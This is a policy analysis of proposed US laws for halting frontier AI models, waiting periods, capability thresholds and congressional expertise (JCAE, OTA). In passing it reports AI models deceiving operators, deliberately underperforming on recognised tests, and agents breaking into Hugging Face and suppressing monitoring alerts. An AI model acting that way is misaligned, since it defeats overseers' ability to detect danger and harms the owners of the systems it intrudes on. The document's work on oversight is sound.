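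Congress could avoid the argument by requiring the figures at every level of automation. Each quarter, a large developer would report the share of research that AI led, how it measured that share, how often people stepped in, and how much it thought the work had sped up. The verifier could compare those answers with the company's logs. Officials would see the share rising well before anyone had to decide whether it counted as recursive self-improvement.

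## Proposals to let government delay or stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, officials could see AI take over a company's research and have no clear power to intervene until a catastrophe was imminent. Other proposals would give the government broader halt authority, the legal power to delay, block or stop a model's training or use. They differ in what triggers the power, who uses it, how much that person must prove and whether the company can appeal. Several would control only a model's release, although an unreleased model caused most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach.

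### What each proposal would stop

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would require any developer that starts training a model using more than 10^26 operations to join a testing program at the Energy Department and hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

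The program would test for dangers such as models deceiving their operators, and would give the company a report. But the bill sets no passing mark, so a company that had cooperated could release its model immediately, even if the model did very badly on the tests. The Energy Secretary could change the compute threshold only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

The bill would give government the power to compel testing more than to stop a model, though that might change. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" and says it would certainly become an active one. That seems plausible, since the department would have to recommend licensing requirements within 360 days. It would also develop options, including "potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely.

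In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a stronger power, which would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators also considered a duty of care, which would oblige developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) attributes these terms to unnamed Senate aides who spoke to Reuters. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should test models. Klobuchar wanted government experts to verify and test them.

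*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive company, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Senator Mark Warner, who was reviewing the bill, complained in The Straits Times' *I'm not a doomer* that much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happen. That is hard to reconcile with a power to block releases, so either the draft was changing quickly or that power was a small part of it.

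One of Warner's two bills, the Secure AI Development Act from July, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release (King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*). PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* adds that the agency would receive the model's weights, and that fines would start at $100,000 a day while a noncompliant model remained available. At that minimum, a year of noncompliance would cost $36.5 million, which a large developer could easily afford. Sen. Warner's office (2026) describes the purpose as mandatory secure testing before deployment. None of these summaries mentions a power to refuse a release, so if the NSA found a serious danger, it might have only three weeks to persuade the company not to release the model.

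Warner and Senator Brian Schatz introduced the second bill on September 24. It would require companies to test new models for safety and security before releasing them (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and a Republican objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

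The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their advanced systems, including by cutting off users. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) does not say who could order a shutdown. This capability is useful under any regulatory regime, because an order to stop a model has no effect if the company can't carry it out. However, it would not stop copies running on thieves' own machines if the weights had been stolen.

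The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place, according to Common Dreams (2026). A summary quoted by WLRN defines superintelligence partly as systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance. The word "match" means the definition would also cover what most people call AGI.

Anthropic has also written a bill, which it circulated in draft in October. The bill would let the federal government, with a judge's approval, block a model's release or use if there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage (The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*).

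| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What they must show | Appeal | Could it stop a model used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Training above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | That the developer did not cooperate with testing | None specified | No |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | A planned release that officials judge unsafe | Government; agency unsettled | Unsettled | Federal court | Apparently not |
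| Warner's Secure AI Development Act | A planned release | Automatic 21-day notice to the NSA | Nothing | Not reported | Apparently not |
| Lieu–Moran | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Possibly |
| Sanders–Casar | The law taking effect (pause); superintelligence (ban) | Congress sets the pause; not reported for the ban | Nothing for the pause; that a system meets the definition for the ban | Not reported | Yes |
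| Anthropic's October draft | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A judge | That the risk is imminent | Presumably a higher court | Possibly |
| Amodei's November principles | Unsafe test results or unmet safety thresholds | A public agency or licensed third party | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |

The Senate negotiators' version would let the government block a release and leave the company to sue, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge first. The order matters because a release can be impossible to undo if outsiders download the weights. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, so requiring one wouldn't necessarily keep the government from acting in time. The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle, because an official who thought a model would become dangerous after three more months of training would probably have no case.

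All of these bills expire with the current Congress in early January. After that, the most relevant text may be Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework, because she could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. She wants independent audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release covered models (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Her bill should specify whether a failed audit would block release.

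### Amodei's speed limit, and what 14 days would do

Amodei has moved from supporting disclosure laws to supporting a power to stop models. In June 2026 he called for mandatory outside tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). He wrote that the release of a model that failed high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. On November 30 he set out five principles for a law:

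1. Developers assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block those that are unsafe.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A powerful new model may not help develop its successors for 60 to 90 days.
5. Developers must meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the government's power to block a model would cover training as well as deployment. That is much broader than the draft Anthropic circulated six weeks earlier. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thinks Anthropic should be judged by that draft, which he says is the only federal bill it has promoted. In October, though, he had called the same draft "pretty reasonable".

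The waiting period is the newest of these proposals. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. A qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants Congress to impose. He said the company might lengthen it (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*).

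A rough calculation shows how much a wait would slow a company down. Suppose the old model keeps helping with research during the wait, and the new one then makes the research *s* times as fast as before. The wait delays the next model by:

delay = length of wait × (1 − 1/*s*)

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
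| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The top row is probably closest to the present. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Several models contributed to that increase, so one new model probably adds much less than a doubling of the pace. If so, Anthropic's own rule delays each model by a couple of days, which is weak evidence that the company is making a sacrifice.

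The formula supports both Amodei and his critics. A wait has little effect while AI contributes little to research, and more as models take over the work, as a control rod should. But a wait can never delay the next model by more than its own length. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the essay would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is largely right about a 90-day wait. The agency's power to extend the wait could therefore matter more than the initial 90 days, and Congress would have to specify what evidence justifies an extension.

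Enforcement would also be difficult. Anthropic exempts safety research from its wait, and Tech Trenches objects that the company draws the line between safety and capabilities work. The distinction is blurry because a model that writes better monitoring software is also improving the company's engineering. Embedded evaluators could check by sampling computing logs if the law gave them access.

### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

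Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's proposal. It calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

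Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They assign no specific role to government. According to Diario TI, the main difference between the two essays is that Amodei wants the law to decide, while OpenAI wants shared standards among developers.

They use other tests too, but favor perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that, or 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

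Perplexity takes little compute to measure and tends to improve smoothly, which makes it attractive as a trigger for government action. But it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If another company's model split the same passage into three tokens and gave the whole passage the same probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be about 6.3. Regulators could fix this by using the same text and counting per character. A harder problem is that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. A company might train a model to be far better at hacking while its perplexity barely changed.

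Altman's views on government approval have changed several times. In 2023 he told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI and be able to revoke licenses. The same month he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a post on governing superintelligence, which they defined as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (The Algorithmic Bridge, *Superintelligence*, 2023). They suggested an international authority that could inspect the largest projects, and raised the possibility of limiting how much frontier AI improves each year.

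By 2025 Sam Altman was calling prior government approval "disastrous". In June 2026 he asked lawmakers to spend more on testing at the Commerce Department but to reject any requirement that companies get federal approval before releasing a model (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, 2026). On November 30 he wrote that limits on superintelligence were "not a natural position for me to be excited about, but I am" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

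These positions are consistent if Altman opposes approvals for today's models but supports limits on much stronger ones. His 2023 proposal already exempted weaker systems. But each time he has supported strict limits, they have applied to something OpenAI had not yet built, and by 2026 he no longer said that a government should enforce them. A committee could clarify his position by asking whether a federal agency should be able to stop OpenAI from training a model past the first threshold if OpenAI believes its safeguards are good enough.

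### Four objections

**Entrenching the leaders.** Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules for frontier developers would be written by companies with large legal teams and would shut out everyone else. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a related complaint in June, writing that Anthropic warns of disaster, races ahead anyway and wants the government "to save us from... you", as quoted in Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Trump has argued nearly the reverse, that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", though the same rules are unlikely to both entrench and bankrupt the same companies.

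The objection applies to some powers more than others. Testing and licensing have fixed costs that burden small challengers most, although Congress could reduce them by having the government test models for free. A waiting period would instead burden the leader if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's does, because a company trying to catch up could use its newest model immediately.

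Opponents of regulation say that any American restriction gives China the advantage. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, but he argues that this lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that export controls can protect it. He backs three export control bills, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to The Business Times. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates. Warner wants cooperation with China and other countries instead of a race.

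The size of the risk depends on how much research AI is doing. If each model made research 1.2 times as fast, a 90-day wait would set an American company back about 45 days over three models, but if each model doubled the speed, the setback would be 135 days, most of a six-month lead. The objection is therefore fairly weak now but would become serious as the wait began to have its intended effect. Congress could require officials to review the length of the wait each year against classified estimates of China's progress.

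**Abuse by officials.** Le Pogam's better point is that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on the officials who would be able to shut it down. In June, unexplained export controls made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, which shows that the danger of abuse is real.

But officials imposed those controls without any halt authority designed for AI safety. A new law could make it harder for them to abuse their power if it set written criteria, required a judge to review every order quickly, and made orders expire after, say, 30 days unless the judge renewed them. It would also have to bar the government from using export controls to get around those limits. Le Pogam would be right about a law that merely added another vague power.

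**Some critics say slowing is too weak.** Sanders compares AI development to driving toward a cliff and says easing off the gas is not enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that judging models one by one will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They say companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

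Their criticism of testing is strong, and it also applies to a permanent ban, since someone has to decide which systems count as superintelligent. The temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill largely avoids this problem by stopping advanced development in general. It is the only proposal here that would clearly work even if every test failed. It would also have by far the largest downside if AGI were decades away, because the pause would last until Congress agreed on comprehensive rules.

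Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz points out that this leaves unclear what Amodei thinks of a pause covering every country. Senators should ask Amodei about this to learn whether he objects to any pause or only to a unilateral one.

### What each power costs if the timeline is wrong

Suppose a full regime, with trained staff, tested methods and secure facilities, takes 24 months to build. This figure is illustrative, but it is close to the 22 months that the FRONTIER Act might take to bring in its first compulsory verifier. If Congress passed a law in January 2027, the regime would be ready in January 2029.

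The table compares three choices. It assumes that the office costs $100 million a year, roughly what the June draft would have authorized for the Commerce Department's testers. It also assumes that requiring approval for every frontier model costs companies and customers $2 billion a year in delays, a number invented for the example.

| Choice | Dangerous AGI arrives in mid-2028 | It arrives in mid-2050 |
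|---|---|---|
| Legislate only once it has arrived | 24 months with no regime | 24 months with no regime |
| Legislate now; every frontier model needs approval | Six months with no regime | Ready 21.5 years early, at a cost of about $45 billion |
| Legislate now; approval needed only after a model crosses a threshold | Six months with no regime | Ready 21.5 years early, at a cost of about $2 billion |

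If Congress waits for proof before acting, the government will lack the power to delay or stop a model for the same period after AGI arrives, whether that is soon or much later, unless Congress sees it coming. Acting now helps most if AGI comes soon, but imposes some burden if it doesn't. A power that stays dormant until a model crosses a set threshold keeps that burden low. Until then, the government would pay for an office and testers, and developers would not need approvals.

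The difference changes how confident a legislator needs to be that AGI will arrive early. Suppose that having the regime ready would prevent an expected loss of $30 billion if AGI arrived in 2030, and nothing extra if it arrived in 2050, because Congress could have built the regime later. If we ignore the small running costs before 2030, requiring approval for every model would be worthwhile only if she thought the chance of early arrival was above 60%. The dormant power would be worthwhile above about 7%, so she could vote for it even if she doubted almost everything Amodei has said about dates.

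Neither version would be ready by mid-2028, so a law should put its simplest parts into effect first. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up its program. A law could require companies to demonstrate a working shutdown within a similar period, using engineers they already employ. The power to seek an emergency court order could take effect on the day the president signed the law, because the courts already exist. These early powers would be crude, but they would be in force for some of the period in which the shortest forecasts place AGI.

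### Thresholds that fail

A dormant power only helps if someone notices that a model has crossed the threshold. If the test missed half of dangerous models, the benefit in the example would fall to $15 billion, and the legislator would need to put the chance of early arrival above about 13% to justify the power. That probability is still low, but a test that missed nearly all dangerous models would be expensive and would falsely reassure the public.

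Training compute is a poor threshold for deciding which models the government can delay or stop. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover nearly every leading model, and it would still go out of date as training became more efficient.

Capability thresholds are closer to what legislators care about, but capability is much harder to measure. Suppose the law required approvals once AI progress at a company was twice as fast as before. METR's interval for the speedup at Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times, so the company and the government could have argued for months about whether it had reached the threshold.

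Developers can also influence the result by choosing favorable tests or stopping training just below a limit, and a model that recognizes a test may deliberately underperform. Mowshowitz worries that companies could easily game required risk reports. He notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's law in addition to its existing policy, and thinks this shows that companies will write one submission for the law and another "for real".

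Congress could reduce these problems by setting several thresholds and letting any one of them trigger the power. Government testers should choose some of the tests without telling the company in advance. If a result is inconclusive, the law could impose a short hold while outsiders investigate, and require the developer to show that the model is below the threshold. A false alarm would then delay a model by weeks instead of years.

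At least one threshold should depend on what models have done, since logs of an intrusion are harder to manipulate than a test score. If OpenAI's discovery on July 5 that agents controlled its server had triggered an automatic two-week hold on its cybersecurity tests, the hold would have covered the whole period in which agents broke into Hugging Face.

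## Expertise inside Congress: the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the Office of Technology Assessment

Under most proposals to stop a model, the people who watch for danger would work for a company or the president. Congress has few people of its own who could check what either says. It has twice created expert bodies to deal with difficult technology. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had the access and power to challenge almost any official, but it came to share the nuclear industry's aims. The Office of Technology Assessment was more independent but had no power, and Congress closed it by ending its funding.

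### What members asked in April 2026

In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and business users. According to AP, one member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another asked about pornographic fakes, and a third feared a model might refuse to let the American military use lethal force. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies.

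Many members were also uneasy about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had limited access to because of its hacking ability. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the government to fund safety research because too little is known about how the models work.

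Crane's question was reasonable, but it could only produce opinions. An aide with technical training could have given him narrower questions, such as which systems Mythos had broken into during tests, how much help people had given it, and whether anyone outside Anthropic had reproduced the result.

Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than developers to write rules for AI, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Developers do understand their models better than Congress does, but they also have money at stake, so Congress needs people who can check their explanations.

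### The committee that shared the secrets

Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946, in the same law that put nuclear technology under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The committee had nine members from each chamber, with no more than five of each nine from one party. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* explains where the committee's unusual power came from.

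**Legislation.** Every bill on atomic energy went to the joint committee, which could send its own version to both chambers. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had that power. The House and Senate usually received the same text, so they seldom had to reconcile two versions. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the yearly bills authorizing the commission's work needed a conference committee.

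The committee employed about 20 people when the law limited most standing committees to ten. Its staff had security clearances, and it could borrow experts from the agency it oversaw.

The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the joint committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The word "currently" mattered because the committee could influence decisions if it learned of them before officials made them. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions on the subject. Stuart Symington had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

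From 1951, the executive branch had to submit some decisions, such as sharing restricted data with another country, to the Joint Committee 30 days before they took effect, so that Congress could block them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress must pass a law to block an executive decision, but Congress can still require an agency to give notice and wait.

The committee's weakness was that most of its members wanted the United States to build more nuclear technology. They often pushed a cautious commission to expand its programs. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". By then Congress had split up the commission, partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. *Public Law 95-110* (1977) abolished the committee too.

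The charge seems largely fair, although early Congresses had wanted the committee to speed up atomic development. Secrecy made the committee's bias harder to correct, because other committees could not see the restricted data and few members could tell when the joint committee was too optimistic. A modern committee responsible for both AI safety and American leadership in AI could develop the same problem, especially if it got most of its information from developers.

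Restoring the joint committee's legal powers might not restore its influence. Most members of Congress knew little about atomic energy and left the subject to the committee, whereas AI affects the work of nearly every committee. The joint committee was also fairly passive until late 1949. If a new House committee formed in January 2027 took that long to become assertive, its two-year term would end before it did.

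### The office that could only advise

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress established in 1972, studied technical questions for committees. A board of six senators and six representatives, equally divided by party, set its policies, according to OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996).

A committee chair could request a study from OTA, either independently or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's board could also commission one, as could the director after consulting the board. For a major study, OTA usually convened a panel of outside experts and interested groups, sent drafts to reviewers, and asked the board to approve publication. At its peak in the early 1990s, OTA had about 140 employees, plus contractors, and cost over $20 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress*.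 That would be roughly $45 million today.

OTA's work on missile defense shows how such an office can test an official forecast. In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defense that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. OTA asked Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, to assess the technology, and gave him access to classified studies. His 1984 paper, *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, examined each of the proposed lasers and particle beams, working out what it would have to do and how the Soviet Union might defeat it. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense was "so remote" that it should not guide public expectations or national policy.

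Pentagon officials wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA sent it to outside reviewers and stood by it. Carter compared what the plan required with what anyone had demonstrated, so he did not need to predict when the weapons would be ready. An analyst could assess a forecast of automated AI research the same way, by listing the steps in the research process and asking the company for evidence that its models can do each one.

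The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, credits OTA with saving $368 million through a study of Social Security's computer plans and at least $60 billion by raising concerns about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal program. The second figure is probably generous, since falling oil prices also weakened the case for synthetic fuel. But even the first figure is many times what OTA cost in its most expensive year.

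Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, after Republicans won both chambers. According to the foundation, the new majority did so mainly to gain the moral authority to cut other parts of government. Some members also argued that the Congressional Research Service could do the work. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* suggests that OTA's neutrality made it hard to defend, because it had presented itself as a source of objective information and Congress already had one. An expert body that avoids taking sides may have few strong defenders when budgets are tight.

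### What Congress's remaining experts can do

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has taken over part of OTA's role. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) counts 16 GAO technology assessments from 2002 to 2019. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140, about the size of OTA's staff.

The team has published on advanced AI, including a 2024 report on how companies train and deploy generative models and a 2025 report on those models' environmental and human effects. The second found that developers generally did not disclose details of their energy and water use. GAO has strong rights to federal records but usually cannot demand a private developer's files. It could examine how well the Commerce Department tests models, but it would need Anthropic's cooperation to check what share of the company's research Claude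 leads.

The Congressional Research Service explains law and policy and answers members' questions in confidence. In 2025 it published a comparison of American and foreign approaches to regulating AI. It can tell a committee what powers the committee has, but it does not run models or inspect companies.

An outside review that Congress ordered in 2018 recommended strengthening both agencies and creating a congressional science adviser's office. That recommendation is weak evidence against reviving OTA because the reviewers did not evaluate that option, as Sargent's report notes. A Harvard paper, *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024), favors expanding GAO's team and bringing OTA back, with each specializing in different work.

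Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it in a spending bill. The main objection is that OTA was slow, with full studies often taking 18 months or more. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in 18 months. A revived office would have to publish short papers and update them every few months.

### The fight over a new committee

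Several Democrats want a committee dedicated to AI. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders for one on September 9, and Ben Ray Luján did so two weeks later. Luján argued that task forces and caucuses had helped members learn but could not build lasting expertise (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He also cautioned Congress against assuming that every prediction about AI will come true.

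In November, John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to support a select committee. Chris Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with the House that would complement existing committees and leave legislation to them, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). He lost the leadership vote to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Schumer has not taken a public position on a new committee.

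Leaders of existing committees have been less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden, who will lead the Finance Committee, told WFTV that he would want to see the specifics. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Commerce chair, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next House speaker, had not ruled out a select panel, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming chairs were lobbying against it. Jay Obernolte had met similar resistance in early 2025, telling Axios (2025) that committees feared a select committee would "steal their jurisdiction away".

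The chairs are protecting their own power, but they have a reasonable argument. Their committees can already write laws, and a new panel that only held hearings would give executives another place to repeat familiar forecasts. But June's AI draft fell under so many committees that somebody needs to coordinate them. Like the atomic energy committee, a select committee could draw its members from the committees most affected and let them keep their existing seats.

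Coordination among existing committees can also fail. Republicans dropped the House Intelligence Committee from this month's questioning of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, saying the committee would hold a separate classified session. A Democratic spokesperson said the chairman had not yet formally asked for one, according to International Business Times Australia's *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026).

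The House already has two less formal groups. Jeffries set up a Democratic commission on AI in December 2025 to develop policy with the "innovation community" and other interested groups, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren (2025). Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports, from a review of campaign finance records, that the commission's five members had received outsized support from AI-linked donors and political committees. That is a fair reason to scrutinize their proposals, though not all of them oppose regulation. Among the members, Ted Lieu co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, and Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government reviews of models.

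The other group is the bipartisan House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began on November 19 with three co-chairs and 26 founding members. Seven of the 26 are Republicans, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists five tasks:

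- develop and endorse safety legislation;
- respond rapidly to AI incidents;
- inform congressional offices and connect them with experts;
- raise public awareness;
- give members outside the main committees a way to shape AI policy.

The caucus plans to bring developers, technical experts and officials together to brief members soon after an incident. That could have helped in July, when nearly two weeks passed between OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face and the first formal request from a House subcommittee. But a caucus cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor. If a developer declined its invitation, the caucus would have to ask one of its members' committees to step in.

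The table compares the options.

| Option | Speed | Access to secret information | Independence from industry | Power to write law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing committees | Can start in January | Good on the intelligence committees; others may need more cleared staff | Varies with members and staff | Full, within their jurisdictions |
| Select committee in one chamber | Weeks to create; longer to staff | Depends on its staff and rules | Varies with members and staff | Only if its chamber grants it |
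| Van Hollen's joint committee | Slower, since both chambers must agree | Depends on its staff and rules | Varies with members and staff | None planned |
| Atomic energy model | Took about three years to become assertive | Very strong | Poor record | Could report bills to both chambers |
| Safety and Innovation Caucus | Possibly days after an incident | No special access | Relies partly on company briefings | None; can propose bills |
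| Revived OTA | Months to hire; a year or more for a full study | Strong, if its staff are cleared | Strong, with a bipartisan board and outside review | None |
| GAO and Congressional Research Service | Already working | Some cleared staff; little access to company files | Strong | None |

No option does well on all four measures. The most practical combination for 2027 is probably to leave legislation and subpoenas with existing committees, give those committees a shared technical team, and use the caucus for early briefings. A select committee would be worth fighting for if its chamber gave it subpoena power and its own experts.

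Whichever body Congress chooses should keep records. In 2023 Schumer organized nine closed forums on AI, giving technology executives extraordinary access to senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that this secrecy contributed to the failure of AI bills. That is hard to prove, since Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, but the forums left no comprehensive public record of what executives predicted.

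### A duty to keep Congress informed

When Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977, it kept one of the committee's best tools. The 1977 law requires the energy secretary and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep the relevant standing committees "fully and currently informed". Congress could therefore create a similar duty for AI without first settling whether to create a new committee.

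The duty would have to work differently, because the government controlled nearly all atomic work in 1946, while companies now know the most about frontier AI. If the law bound only the government's testers at CAISI, they could tell Congress only what developers had told them. In September, ten House members from both parties warned that Congress cannot rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Relying on companies' own reports of capabilities raises the same problem.

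The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would help a little. It would direct CAISI to track how well AI does AI research and let federal evaluators request developers' internal figures, including estimates of work done without human review, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. But the bill relies on developers' testing agreements with the government, and the summary doesn't mention any duty to inform Congress.

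A stronger law could use a sentence like this:

> Each large frontier developer shall keep the Secretary of Commerce and the designated committees of Congress fully and currently informed of any defined capability change in a model it is training, testing or using, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The law would then have to define the changes. The triggers below are illustrative.

| Change | What would trigger a notice | A similar event in 2026 |
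|---|---|---|
| AI takes over more research | The share of research it leads passes 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% | Anthropic's figure of 26% for August |
| Research speeds up | The best estimate of AI's effect passes 1.5, 2 or 3 times the earlier pace | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| A danger becomes harder to rule out | The company moves a model to a higher risk level under its own framework | OpenAI's reported "High" rating for self-improvement |
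| Monitoring gets weaker | Models can disable it, or an important test stops giving usable results | OpenAI's agents suppressing alerts |
| The company's expectations change | Its planning date for automated research moves by six months or more | Not public |

The last trigger would give Congress the company's own planning forecast.

Developers might have seven days to report a change. They should also file a quarterly statement signed by an executive, even if nothing has changed. Section 1001, the false-statements law, would cover a signed statement that no trigger has been met. The new reporting duty would also help close that law's gap for companies that stay silent about a dangerous result.

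The Commerce Secretary and the director of the NSA should also be required to report what government tests find. Notices should go to both the chair and the senior minority member of each designated committee, so that the minority need not rely on letters that companies can ignore. Other members should be able to read the notices in a secure room. That would avoid the monopoly on information that made the atomic energy committee so hard to challenge.

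The strongest reason for doubt is that the two congressional intelligence committees have had a right to be "fully and currently informed" since the 1970s, yet the 9/11 Commission still called their oversight "dysfunctional" in 2004. A right to information does little good without people who can understand it and members willing to press for more. Too many reports can also make the important ones easy to miss. By one count, a single year's spending bill imposed 60 reporting requirements on the Department of Homeland Security.

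Congress could limit that problem by keeping the list of triggers short and hiring specialists to read the notices. Twenty of them at $250,000 each, including overhead, would cost $5 million a year, far less than OTA did. The specialists could ask a company to explain a sudden jump in its figures, compare those figures with other developers', and tell members when a notice did not support the claims in a chief executive's speech.

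The president could veto such a law, but committees do not have to wait for the law to act. In January they could send the same list of triggers to every large developer as a standing request, then decide whether to subpoena any that refuse.
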